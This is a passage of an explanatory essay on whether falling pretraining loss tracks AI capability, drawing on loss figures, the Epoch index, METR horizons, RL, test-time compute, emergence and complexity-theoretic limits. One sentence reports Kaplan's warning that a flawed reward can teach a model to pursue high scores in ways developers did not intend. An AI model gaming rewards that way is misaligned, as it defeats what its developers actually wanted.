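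Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) calls this possible but unlikely, and notes that OpenAI admits the test sample is small. It also mentions a concern about the tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, which OpenAI changed between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. For example, a model might have a loss of 0.90 per token on a file of 1,000 tokens. If a new tokenizer divides the file into 900 longer tokens and the model predicts the file equally well, its loss per token rises to 1.00. If OpenAI did not correct for this, the change could have hidden some progress between the two models. It would not explain the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

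Ord also objects that recent models train on more code, which would make them better at predicting code in particular. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (Ivanov, 2026) tested 19 models whose parameters anyone can download on code, web text and a mixture of other material. The models' losses on the three kinds of text correlated strongly, so the choice of code as the test text may not matter much, although OpenAI's models could differ.

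The acceleration, if real, may not last. In *gw's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, fixed the problem in early 2026 and then applied two years of research all at once. The average fall from GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra was about 0.04 a year, which may be a better guide to the future than either of METR's two rates.

Anthropic's figures fit this explanation fairly well. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and first author of the 2020 study of scaling laws, published them in reply to Pachocki (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). They come from a different test, so only changes within one company are comparable. Loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.237 for Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best released model as of early December 2026, an average of about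 0.02 a year. From Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 to Claude Opus 5.5 in September, it fell from 0.250 to 0.243, or about 0.017 a year, slightly slower than the average since 2023, although 机器之心 sees a sharp acceleration in 2026. Loss fell faster in unreleased models, from 0.238 in August to 0.225 in November, but three months is a short period from which to judge a trend.

Neither company's curve shows how much of the fall in loss came from more compute. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes OpenAI's data as support for his title but would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, has partly answered the question for Claude. He wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026 each took less than $10^{26}$ FLOP to train, in many cases far less. Grok 4 took $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP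 in 2025. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in ability to better algorithms, though finding them takes a lot of compute for experiments. Loss can therefore fall quickly without a larger training run, which supports the expectation that progress will continue but weakens the claim that it comes from compute.

The lowest possible loss on OpenAI's code is also unknown, as Pachocki acknowledges. If it were 0.6, OpenAI would have closed two thirds of the gap to it since GPT-3.5, but if it were 0.3, less than 40 per cent.

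### The Epoch index and METR's time horizons

To find out what a lower loss is worth, researchers need a separate measure of ability. Single benchmarks don't last long, because models soon reach the top score. Epoch AI combines many of them into the Epoch Capabilities Index, which works like the Elo ratings of chess players. Each model has a capability $C$, and each benchmark has a difficulty $D$ and a slope $s$. A standard S-curve connecting them is

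$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s(C - D)}}$$

Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1. A model with a capability of 140 would score 50 per cent, one with 150 would score 73 per cent, and one with 160 would score 88 per cent. A computer program looks for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the published scores. Once models have nearly mastered one benchmark, their scores on harder ones distinguish them.

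Since the first reasoning models in September 2024, the best score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI, compared with 6 points a year for models that do not reason at length. A straight line on this index while compute grows exponentially seems to fit Altman's claim that intelligence rises with the logarithm of resources, but whether the line is straight depends partly on the formula chosen for the index. Going from 150 to 160 may not be the same increase in intelligence as going from 140 to 150, just as equal steps on an IQ scale may not be equal amounts of intelligence.

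The index also combines abilities that may develop separately into one number. Epoch AI looked for acceleration in four measures of progress and found it in three. The exception was WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine learning programming problems that allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools. Developers have not focused their recent training on such conditions, which might explain the difference.

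METR's time horizons have a more intuitive unit, the time that people take over the same tasks, which are mostly in software. METR fits a curve like

$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^b}$$

where $P(t)$ is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person time $t$, and $b$ sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. The horizon $h$ is the length of task at which the chance is 50 per cent. The example in AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast interview with one of the method's developers, is Claude Opus 4.5, with a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes. If $b$ were 1, that model would complete about 91 per cent of half-hour tasks and 9 per cent of those that take a person two days of non-stop work. The figure refers to human time, and the model itself may finish much sooner.

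AI time horizons have doubled about every four months, but some doublings are harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long hardly differ in difficulty for machines. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A period of fast growth might only mean that models were moving through the range where longer tasks are hardly more difficult.

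The human times are uncertain too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, but that the horizons themselves were less reliable. If METR's testers were systematically faster or slower than typical people, the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a horizon of 10 hours might really be 4 hours or 23.

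The original set of tasks also became too easy. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* quotes METR as finding that Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, near the top of what METR could then measure. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated the evaluation with longer tasks and more open-ended ones. It reported continued exponential growth in some abilities but weaker results on tasks that need judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. A 16-hour horizon in software therefore doesn't mean that a model can do any task that takes a person 16 hours.

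### Equal loss and unequal ability

Kaplan's article gives losses as well as scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. The figures below come from 机器之心's report. Anthropic tested Claude models in their best internal setup and OpenAI models in their public setup, so comparisons within a company are safer than comparisons between the two.

| Company | Model | Loss | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
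| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| OpenAI | o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| OpenAI | o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
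| Anthropic | Unreleased, August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic | Unreleased, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

The models with the lowest loss are generally the most capable, as we would expect from Pachocki's argument. But o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost the same loss. At 6 points a year, that gain would have taken more than three and a half years. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower. Anthropic's unreleased August model also has a lower loss than Opus 5.5 but a lower score.

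The gain in ability that accompanies a given drop in loss also varies. The index rose 4.7 points from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 while loss fell by 0.002, and 4.8 points from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2 while loss fell by 0.011. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that OpenAI's loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and attributes most of OpenAI's progress in that time to training after pretraining and to models that reason before they answer.

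Lower loss does seem to help when other things stay roughly equal. Neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4.5 reasons at length before answering, but GPT-4.5 predicts better and scores 10 points higher.

Ivanov tried to measure the two contributions separately in the same 19 models. They all reason before answering, were released between January 2025 and July 2026, and have between 8 billion and a trillion parameters. He fitted a formula that predicts a model's Epoch score from its loss and release date. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year, so the gains at fixed loss were 52 per cent of that rate, with a margin of error from 35 to 75 per cent.

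About half of the progress therefore seems to have come without better prediction. The estimate doesn't show that this half could continue without improvements in pretraining, since pretraining was improving throughout the period when the sampled models appeared. If loss stopped falling, later training might bring smaller gains, or developers might put more effort into it and get larger ones. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading closed models.

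Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, partly because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he objects that it misses everything a model learns from reinforcement learning, and that developers could easily make it look worse than it is. They could change the last part of the training schedule, add other objectives, or use a method that does not predict the next token at all, without harming the finished product. (Pachocki wants developers to pace AI progress with shared limits on loss, to which Kaplan also objects that limiting pretraining alone might push them towards riskier amounts of reinforcement learning.)

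Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, describe an extreme case, a model that never uses the letter Z. It gives probability zero to every word containing a Z, so its loss on ordinary text is infinite. It could still be extremely capable, since few problems require that letter. A high loss therefore doesn't prove low ability, so loss can't be the same thing as intelligence.

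### Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks

Pretraining rewards a model for predicting what people wrote, while reinforcement learning rewards it for succeeding at a task. As in the training on formal proofs, a program checks many attempts, and training makes the steps in successful attempts more probable and those in failed attempts less so. Pachocki's figures don't include the effect of reinforcement learning, because he measured each model before this stage. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) attributes much of the difference between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning.

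Reinforcement learning usually comes after pretraining because it provides much less information, especially to a model that rarely succeeds. A model with a loss of 0.9 nats per token that reads 10,000 tokens of code receives up to 13,000 bits of information it didn't already have, or about 1.3 bits per token. If it writes 10,000 tokens and a checker reports only success or failure, it receives at most 1 bit. If it succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, it receives an average of about 0.01 bits per attempt. A model that starts from random parameters would almost never succeed, so it would learn almost nothing.

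This supports Pachocki's view that the later stages harness what the model learns in pretraining. Those stages are still important, because one bit about whether a proof works can be far more useful than thousands of bits about how a programmer names variables. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that today's pretrained models are good enough for further training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher.

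When OpenAI introduced o1 in September 2024, it published charts showing that accuracy on a mathematics competition rose by roughly the same amount with each doubling of the compute used for reinforcement learning, over the range tested.

When returns are logarithmic, early gains require little extra compute because the starting amount is small. Suppose that pretraining uses 100 units of compute and reinforcement learning uses 1. Increasing reinforcement learning a hundredfold raises the total only from 101 units to 200, but the next hundredfold increase raises it to 10,100. For Grok 4 in 2025, xAI used almost as much compute on reinforcement learning as on pretraining, so developers may already have achieved many of these early gains.

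The timing of recent progress fits a one-off gain of this kind. According to Epoch AI, the best Epoch score began growing almost twice as fast in April 2024. In a late-2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the blogger nostalgebraist argues that this was mainly an acceleration at OpenAI. Anthropic's progress sped up by about the same factor, but only in late 2025. If new methods had kept multiplying the rate of progress, the leading models should have improved faster twice, but each company's progress sped up only once, perhaps when it began large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. The data are sparse and noisy, though, and some people attribute Anthropic's acceleration to AI systems that help with its research.

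Reinforcement learning also depends on reliable checks of a model's output, so it is harder to apply to decisions such as which research project to start than to programming or mathematics. Anthropic runs thousands of training environments, and Kaplan warns that a badly designed reward in even one of them can teach a model to pursue high scores in ways its developers did not want.

### Test-time compute

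A language model does about the same amount of computation for each token, whether the question is easy or hard. If it has to answer at once, it must find the whole solution in very few steps, but if it writes out its reasoning first, it can use earlier results in later steps, as people do in long multiplication. Longer reasoning therefore uses extra computation to improve answers without changing the model's parameters. It does not lower the model's loss, which OpenAI acknowledges, according to overfeed.news.

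Another way to spend compute is to make many attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ each time, the chance of at least one success in $k$ independent attempts is

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

If $p$ is 1 per cent, the chance of at least one success is 63 per cent with 100 attempts and 99 per cent with 460. Repeated attempts are very useful if a checker can pick out the correct answer. Without a checker, the model has to choose among its own attempts and may reject a correct one. If $p$ is one in a million, a 63 per cent chance of success requires a million attempts, so test-time compute works best on problems that a model can almost solve already.

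In OpenAI's results for o1, scores rose slowly with extra attempts at each problem. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, o1 solved 74 per cent of the problems with one attempt at each. It solved 83 per cent by taking the most common answer from 64 attempts, and 93 per cent by using a scoring program to choose among 1,000. The extra 19 percentage points therefore took 1,000 times as many attempts. The scores of o3 on ARC-AGI-1 also rose slowly with extra compute.

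Developers pay for training once, but they or their customers pay for test-time compute on every question. If rising scores depended on spending ever more per task, progress could stop when the machines became more expensive than people. Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* argues against this explanation of recent progress. A comment on the post proposes checking whether the cost of running the models doubles faster than their time horizons. A person's wages for a task rise with the time it takes, so if costs double no faster than horizons, the machines don't become more expensive relative to people.

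Test-time compute may also explain why OpenAI's loss broke its trend in 2026 while the Epoch index and METR's ability index did not. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers suggest that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. A model could then predict much better than its predecessor yet gain less than expected on tests that allow long reasoning. This is a hypothesis from a note that METR reviewed less thoroughly than its usual research.

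### Emergent abilities

Even if lower loss reliably meant higher average ability, researchers might not be able to predict when a particular ability will appear. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues, mostly at Google, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. Versions of GPT-3, for example, scored close to zero at simple arithmetic until training compute reached about $2 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, and then improved sharply.

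Rylan Schaeffer and two colleagues at Stanford answered in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the tests. Suppose that a sum has a five-digit answer and a model gets each digit right with probability $p$. If only a perfect answer counts, the score is $p^5$:

| Chance of getting each digit right | Loss per digit | Chance of a perfect answer |
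|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 3% |
| 80% | 0.22 | 33% |
| 95% | 0.05 | 77% |

The model gets steadily better at predicting each digit, but its score on whole answers stays near zero for a long time and then climbs quickly. When Schaeffer and his colleagues gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, GPT-3's arithmetic improved gradually instead of suddenly. They also found that more than 92 per cent of the emergent abilities reported on one large collection of tests appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gave partial credit.

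This is a convincing explanation of many of the curves, but it doesn't remove the practical problem. People who use a program or a proof usually need the whole thing to be correct, so the all-or-nothing score is often the one that matters. Researchers could predict that score if they knew how many steps a task had and how reliable the model would be at each one, but for most useful tasks they know neither. Multiple-choice scores are also hard to predict, because they depend on the probabilities that a model gives to the wrong options as well as the right one, and researchers can infer little about those from loss on ordinary text.

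Some jumps also remain when the scoring rule changes. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues, in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), found tasks on which models did no better than chance until their loss fell below a threshold, even when the scoring gave partial credit. Models of different sizes performed similarly at the same loss, which supports Pachocki's choice of measure. But researchers found the thresholds only after training models with losses above and below them.

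The same difficulty arises with frontier models. OpenAI says that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and it expects further transformative capabilities between 0.70 and 0.68. If loss keeps falling by 0.156 a year, successors to OpenAI's unreleased November model will reach that range by early 2027. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for his warnings about AI, commented that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. "Transformative" could mean many things, so OpenAI could predict the next model's loss correctly and still not know what the model will be able to do.

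## Limits that more data and computation cannot remove

Mathematicians have proved that some tasks are beyond every model. However much data and compute a developer had, some problems would still have no general solution, some would take too long to solve, and for others the data would be of the wrong kind. If people face the same limits, though, they are no reason to expect machines to stop at our level.

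### The halting problem

Nadin's argument about endless loops relied on the halting problem. Turing's 1936 work implies that nobody can write a program that correctly determines whether any given program will eventually stop.

Suppose somebody had written a checker that reads the text of any program, together with an input, and always says correctly whether the program would stop on that input. A programmer could then write a second program, called Contrary, that reads the text of any program and uses the checker to find out whether that program would stop if given its own text as input. Contrary loops for ever if the answer is yes and stops at once if the answer is no.

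When Contrary is run on its own text, it loops if the checker predicts that it will stop, and stops if the checker predicts that it will loop. The checker is wrong either way, so a checker that is always right cannot exist. The proof does not depend on how the checker works, so a neural network of any size would fail too.

A checker can still be right about many programs if it is allowed to answer "don't know" about the rest, and more compute helps it settle more programs. For example, in 2024 an online group of researchers finished working out which of the roughly 17 trillion Turing machines with five states and two symbols stop on a blank tape. Of those that do, the slowest takes 47,176,870 steps. But no method works for machines of every size. Researchers have designed a machine with 745 states that stops only if the standard axioms of mathematics contradict each other. If they don't,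 the machine runs for ever, but nobody can prove that from the axioms.

### Lucas and Penrose on human minds

The philosopher John Lucas, in 1961, and later Roger Penrose argued that human minds escape such limits. They started from a theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931. Take any system F of axioms and mechanical rules that covers basic arithmetic and is consistent, meaning that it never proves a contradiction. Gödel showed how to write a statement of arithmetic, G, that amounts to "F cannot prove this statement". A consistent F cannot prove G, so G is true. Lucas and Penrose reasoned roughly as follows:

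1. Suppose that F proves exactly the arithmetic that a human mathematician could ever establish.
2. F cannot prove G.
3. The mathematician can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G is true.
4. So the mathematician can establish something that F cannot, which contradicts the supposition.

Since F could be any machine, they concluded that no machine can match the mathematician.

The standard reply is that step 3 assumes the mathematician knows that F is consistent. Without that knowledge, Gödel's reasoning shows only that G is true if F is consistent, which F can also prove. F is supposed to describe the mathematician's own reasoning, and nobody can be sure that their own reasoning will never lead to a contradiction. The logician Gottlob Frege spent years building arithmetic on axioms he thought were safe, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to him with a contradiction that followed from them.

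The philosopher C. H. Whiteley answered Lucas with a sentence along the lines of "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Lucas would contradict himself by asserting it, so it is true, and everyone else can say so without contradiction. This does not show that other people's minds work on a higher principle than his.

The reply does not prove that minds are machines, so people may still have some power that machines lack, but any such power has not kept mathematicians ahead of machines. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reports that on 20 November an Anthropic mathematician unveiled a proof, made with Claude's help, of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859.

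### Why faster machines hardly help with some problems

Many problems have a method that always works but takes far too long. Suppose a host is choosing dinner guests under rules such as "Ann comes, or Bob comes, or Carl stays away". Computer scientists call this problem 3-SAT, because each rule offers three ways to satisfy it. With $n$ possible guests, the obvious method is to try all $2^n$ guest lists.

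A computer that checks a billion lists a second gets through about $8.6 \times 10^{13}$ in a day, which is enough for 46 guests. A computer a thousand times faster can manage only 56, because

$$\log_2 1000 \approx 10$$

Other methods gain more from the same improvement:

| Steps needed | Largest $n$ in a day | Largest $n$ with a computer 1,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| $n^3$ | 44,000 | 440,000 |
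| $2^{n/2}$ | 92 | 112 |
| $2^n$ | 46 | 56 |

Even if all the world's computers together ran at *GATE*'s central ceiling of $2 \times 10^{38}$ operations a year, and checking each list took one operation, they could check every possible list for at most 127 guests in a year.

Faster methods exist for 3-SAT, but for some problems the best known methods still take nearly as many steps as the table's exponential rows. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the best methods take roughly $2^n$ steps for the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour through $n$ cities. They take roughly $2^{n/2}$ steps for subset sum, which asks whether some of $n$ given numbers add up to a target.

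A proposed guest list, like a finished Sudoku, is quick to check. Problems whose answers can be checked quickly belong to a class called NP. The class P contains the problems that a computer can solve quickly, in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$. If P equals NP, then every problem whose answers are quick to check is also quick to solve, in this technical sense. Most computer scientists believe that the two classes differ, but nobody has published a proof. Lance Fortnow explains in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that a fast method for any one of tens of thousands of NP problems would give fast methods for all the others.

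### What AI proved about hard problems in 2026

For more than 25 years researchers relied on a stronger assumption, the exponential time hypothesis. It holds that solving 3-SAT takes at least $2^{cn}$ steps in the worst case, for some fixed $c$ above zero. In October, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced that the hypothesis is false, and Anthropic soon released a proof of its own. Their algorithms take about

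$$2^{O(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n})}$$

steps, so the exponent becomes a smaller and smaller fraction of $n$ as $n$ grows. A month later the mathematician John D. Cook described a simpler refutation (Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*).

This shocked theorists, but it has no practical use for problems like planning the dinner. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility unless the problem has at least $2^{131071}$ variables or clauses (guests or rules, in the example). The observable universe has only about $2^{266}$ atoms. Anthropic's algorithm has a similar drawback. Majdoddin (2026) improved it in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, but estimated that even the improved version would beat the best older methods only above $2^{8.6 \times 10^9}$ variables. He also proved, under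 his model of how much computation they need, that a broad class of similar algorithms could not beat the older methods below about $2^{6000}$ variables.

The theory of hard problems has survived with small changes. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, return to a weaker hypothesis from 1990, that no method can solve 3-SAT in $2^{n^{0.99}}$ steps, or with any other power of $n$ below 1 in the exponent. The hypothesis remains plausible, and they show that many of the old results follow from it with slightly smaller exponents. The difference doesn't matter in practice, because for a million variables $2^{n^{0.99}}$ is still about $2^{871{,}000}$.

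AI systems also proved that some faster methods cannot exist. The determinant of a two-by-two matrix with rows $a, b$ and $c, d$ is $ad - bc$, and its permanent is $ad + bc$. For larger matrices too, the permanent has the same terms as the determinant but with every sign positive. A computer can find a determinant quickly. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) describes how Anthropic and OpenAI each proved in November that no formula-like circuit of additions and multiplications can find the permanent quickly, because the number of operations must grow faster than any fixed power of the matrix's size.

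Machine learning relies heavily on matrix multiplication. *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (Aaronson, 2026) reports OpenAI's proof that the best possible exponent for multiplying two $n \times n$ matrices is exactly 9/4. The method taught in schools takes about $n^3$ steps, and many researchers had expected the best exponent to be 2. Developers could still find ways to train models with fewer matrix multiplications, but the proof rules out any multiplication algorithm with a lower exponent.

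Fortnow does not expect to see a proof that settles P versus NP in his lifetime, whether by a person or a machine, but Aaronson feels "in my bones" that one is near. Both think that P and NP probably differ. Aaronson lowered his confidence in this from 97 to 95 per cent when the exponential time hypothesis was refuted, then raised it to 96 because of the result on permanents.

### Worst cases and ordinary cases

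All these results concern the worst case, and the problems people have in practice are often much easier. In 2006 researchers found a tour through 85,900 points on a computer chip and proved that no other tour was shorter. A method that took $2^n$ steps could never have finished, but a cleverer search could use patterns in the points. Fortnow likewise thinks that P and NP could differ while today's programs and neural networks work well on the problems we care about.

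Often an approximate answer will do. Suppose a teacher wants to divide a class into two groups that separate as many pairs of quarrelling children as possible. Finding the best division is hard, but a method from the 1990s is guaranteed to separate at least 87.8 per cent as many pairs as the best division would. Approximation has limits too, however. In October, OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. According to *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), this implies that for a range of problems it is NP-hard to guarantee even slightly better approximations than the standard methods give. The release also included direct proofs for the main examples, including the teacher's problem. But a school class is unlikely to be a worst case, so the teacher can probably do much better than the guarantee.

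Cryptographers deliberately choose problems that are hard to solve. A cipher with a 256-bit key has $2^{256}$ possible keys, and no conceivable computer could try them all. A clever machine might find a flaw in the cipher, but if there is no flaw, extra intelligence won't help.

People are no better off. A person who checked one guest list a second, without a break, would manage 16 guests in a day.

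### Learning without assumptions

Suppose mushrooms are large or small, red or brown, and spotted or plain, which makes eight kinds. Someone has tested six of these kinds and found that three of them, all red, were poisonous and the other three, all brown, were harmless. It seems obvious that the remaining red kind is poisonous and the remaining brown kind is harmless.

But there are four possibilities for the two untested kinds: both are poisonous, neither is, only the red one is, or only the brown one is. If all four are equally likely, a person who judges by colour will be right about one of the two kinds on average, and so will someone who tosses a coin or assumes that the pattern will reverse. The no free lunch theorem, which David Wolpert published in 1996, generalises this example. All learning methods do equally well on unseen cases when their results are averaged over every possible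 rule connecting inputs to answers.

The theorem does not rule out general intelligence, because it gives every conceivable rule the same weight, and nearly all conceivable rules have no pattern. A black-and-white picture of ten by ten dots can take $2^{100}$ forms, and a typical rule for sorting those pictures into two classes would take about $10^{30}$ bits to write down, more than all the world's computers can store. The rules that matter in our world tend to be much more regular, and Solomonoff's predictor exploits this by giving simpler programs more weight.

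The theorem does refute the idea that a machine could learn from data without assumptions. Every successful learner has an inductive bias, a tendency to prefer some patterns over others. For example, the networks that first did well at recognising photographs detect the same small patterns everywhere in an image, which suits photographs but would be useless for a list of telephone numbers. People have inductive biases too, and would do no better than chance in a world without regularities.

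### A proof that learning to be human is intractable

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, make a stronger claim: that they have proved it is infeasible to build human-like intelligence by machine learning. They accept that thinking is a form of computation, so they have no quarrel with the idea that a suitable program exists. Their claim is that nobody could find it by learning from data in a reasonable time.

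They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works in ideal conditions. She can draw as many examples as she likes of situations and of how people behave in them, with no errors. She can use any machine learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. Her task is to find a program $A$, below some maximum length, that does at least slightly better than chance:

$$p_A \ge p_{\text{random}} + \epsilon(n)$$

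In this formula, $p_A$ is the chance that the program does something a person might do in a situation drawn at random, $p_{\text{random}}$ is the same chance for a behaviour picked at random, and $n$ is the amount of information needed to describe the situation. The margin $\epsilon(n)$ can be small, but it must not shrink too fast as situations get more complex. For example, if 10 out of 100 behaviours would be human-like, a random choice succeeds 10 per cent of the time, and the program has to do only a little better.

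The proof connects Dr. Ingenia's task to another problem that computer scientists know to be hard. In that problem, someone receives examples of questions with yes-or-no answers. Either a short, fast program can predict all the answers, or no short program can do noticeably better than a coin toss, and the task is to find out which. Anyone with a fast learning method could find out by running it on the examples and checking whether the resulting program beats chance on new ones. That would solve the hard problem quickly, which should be impossible. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that anything like a human mind is astronomically unlikely within the next few decades, and that present systems are at best "decoys".

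*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) identifies a gap in this argument. The learning method in the proof has to work on data from any source that a computer can sample efficiently, whereas Dr. Ingenia's has to work only on human behaviour, which is highly structured. People playing chess, for instance, nearly always make legal moves. A method could exploit that structure to learn human behaviour and still fail on the artificial examples that make the general problem hard.

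Guerzhoy shows that ignoring this distinction leads to false conclusions. If "human behaviour" in the proof were replaced with "the correct labels for a collection of photographs", the same steps would show that no machine can feasibly learn to label them, though neural networks learned to do this in 2012. The steps would even rule out learning to tell bright images from dark ones. The proof establishes only that no efficient method can learn everything, which researchers have known since the 1980s.

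To repair the proof, someone would have to describe human behaviour mathematically and show that behaviour of that kind is hard to learn. One idea is to include people who carry out calculations that are practically impossible to reverse, such as those used in cryptography. But people do such calculations on paper or with computer programs, and a learner that saw their working or the program would have a much easier task.

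This reply seems to refute the proof, but Guerzhoy does not claim to have shown that learning human behaviour is feasible. Language models are some evidence that it is, since they predict what people write far better than chance. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the theorem is about how the difficulty grows as situations get more complex, and it could still be true even if models succeed at any particular size.

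### Seeing, doing and imagining

The computer scientist Judea Pearl has argued that a learner cannot answer some questions however much data of the usual kind it has. He divides questions about causes into three levels. *Association* questions are about which things occur together, such as whether people who take a certain supplement are healthier. *Intervention* questions are about what would happen if someone acted, such as whether people would become healthier if a doctor gave them the supplement. *Counterfactual* questions are about what would have happened if something had been different, such as whether Alice, who took the supplement and is healthy, would have been ill without it.

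Suppose that a survey of 1,000 people gives these results:

| | Healthy | Not healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Take the supplement | 400 | 100 |
| Do not take it | 200 | 300 |

So 80 per cent of those who take the supplement are healthy, compared with 40 per cent of the others. One explanation is that people decide at random whether to take it, and it works. Another is that it does nothing, but the 500 richest people all take it and none of the others do, and money keeps people healthy. Both explanations fit the table perfectly. If a doctor gave the supplement to everyone, however, they would predict different results:

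$$P(\text{healthy} \mid do(\text{take})) = 0.8 \quad \text{or} \quad \frac{0.8 + 0.4}{2} = 0.6$$

Pearl's symbol $do$ marks an action rather than an observation. A survey of a billion people would make the figures of 80 and 40 per cent more precise but would not help anyone choose between the explanations. Asking about income would reveal the second explanation, but only if someone thought to ask, and other hidden causes would remain possible.

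An experiment can show whether the supplement affects health. If a coin toss decides who takes it, rich and poor people will be about equally common in both groups, and any large difference in health must come from the supplement. But even an experiment may not show whether a particular patient would have recovered without treatment, which is a counterfactual question. Suppose half the patients given a drug in such a trial recover, and so do half of those not given it. The drug may do nothing, or half the patients may recover only if they take it and the other half only if they don't. If Bob took the drug and recovered, it made no difference to him in the first case and cured him in the second. A trial that gives each patient only one treatment cannot distinguish these cases without further information.

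Pearl's levels limit what anyone, including a human statistician, can learn from observation alone. Machine learning systems are not always limited to observation, so this is a weaker objection to machine learning than it may seem. A system that acts can run experiments, as Astra did when it tested its guesses about the rules of unfamiliar games. A language model can also learn from reports of experiments that people have already done. The sentence "In a randomised trial, the supplement had no effect", for example, answers a question about intervention. Such reports cannot help when nobody has done the experiment.

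### Chaos and the pace of experiments

Some systems are hard to predict even for someone who knows exactly how they work. Take a number between 0 and 1, double it, drop any whole-number part, and repeat. Starting from 0.3, this gives 0.6, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and so on. A person who measured the starting number as 0.3001 would at first predict these numbers almost correctly, but the error doubles at every step. After ten steps it has grown from 0.0001 to about 0.1, and a few steps later the predictions are worthless.

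This is chaos: small errors grow exponentially. If they grow at a rate $\lambda$, the starting error is $\delta_0$ and the largest tolerable error is $\Delta$, then a forecast stays useful for a time

$$T = \frac{1}{\lambda} \ln \frac{\Delta}{\delta_0}$$

If errors in a weather forecast double every two days, forecasting ten days further ahead requires measurements 32 times as precise, and every ten days after that requires another 32-fold increase. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that the atmosphere may be even harder to predict, because smaller disturbances grow faster. Each doubling of precision would then extend the forecast by less time than the one before, and no improvement in precision would take detailed forecasts beyond a few weeks.

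A machine may not need a long forecast if it can act. Nobody can predict which way a broom balanced on a fingertip will tip a minute from now, but many people can keep it up by watching it and making small corrections. An intelligent system could similarly manage a power grid or a patient's illness without predicting either very far ahead. But it could not tell a farmer today whether it will rain on a particular afternoon next summer.

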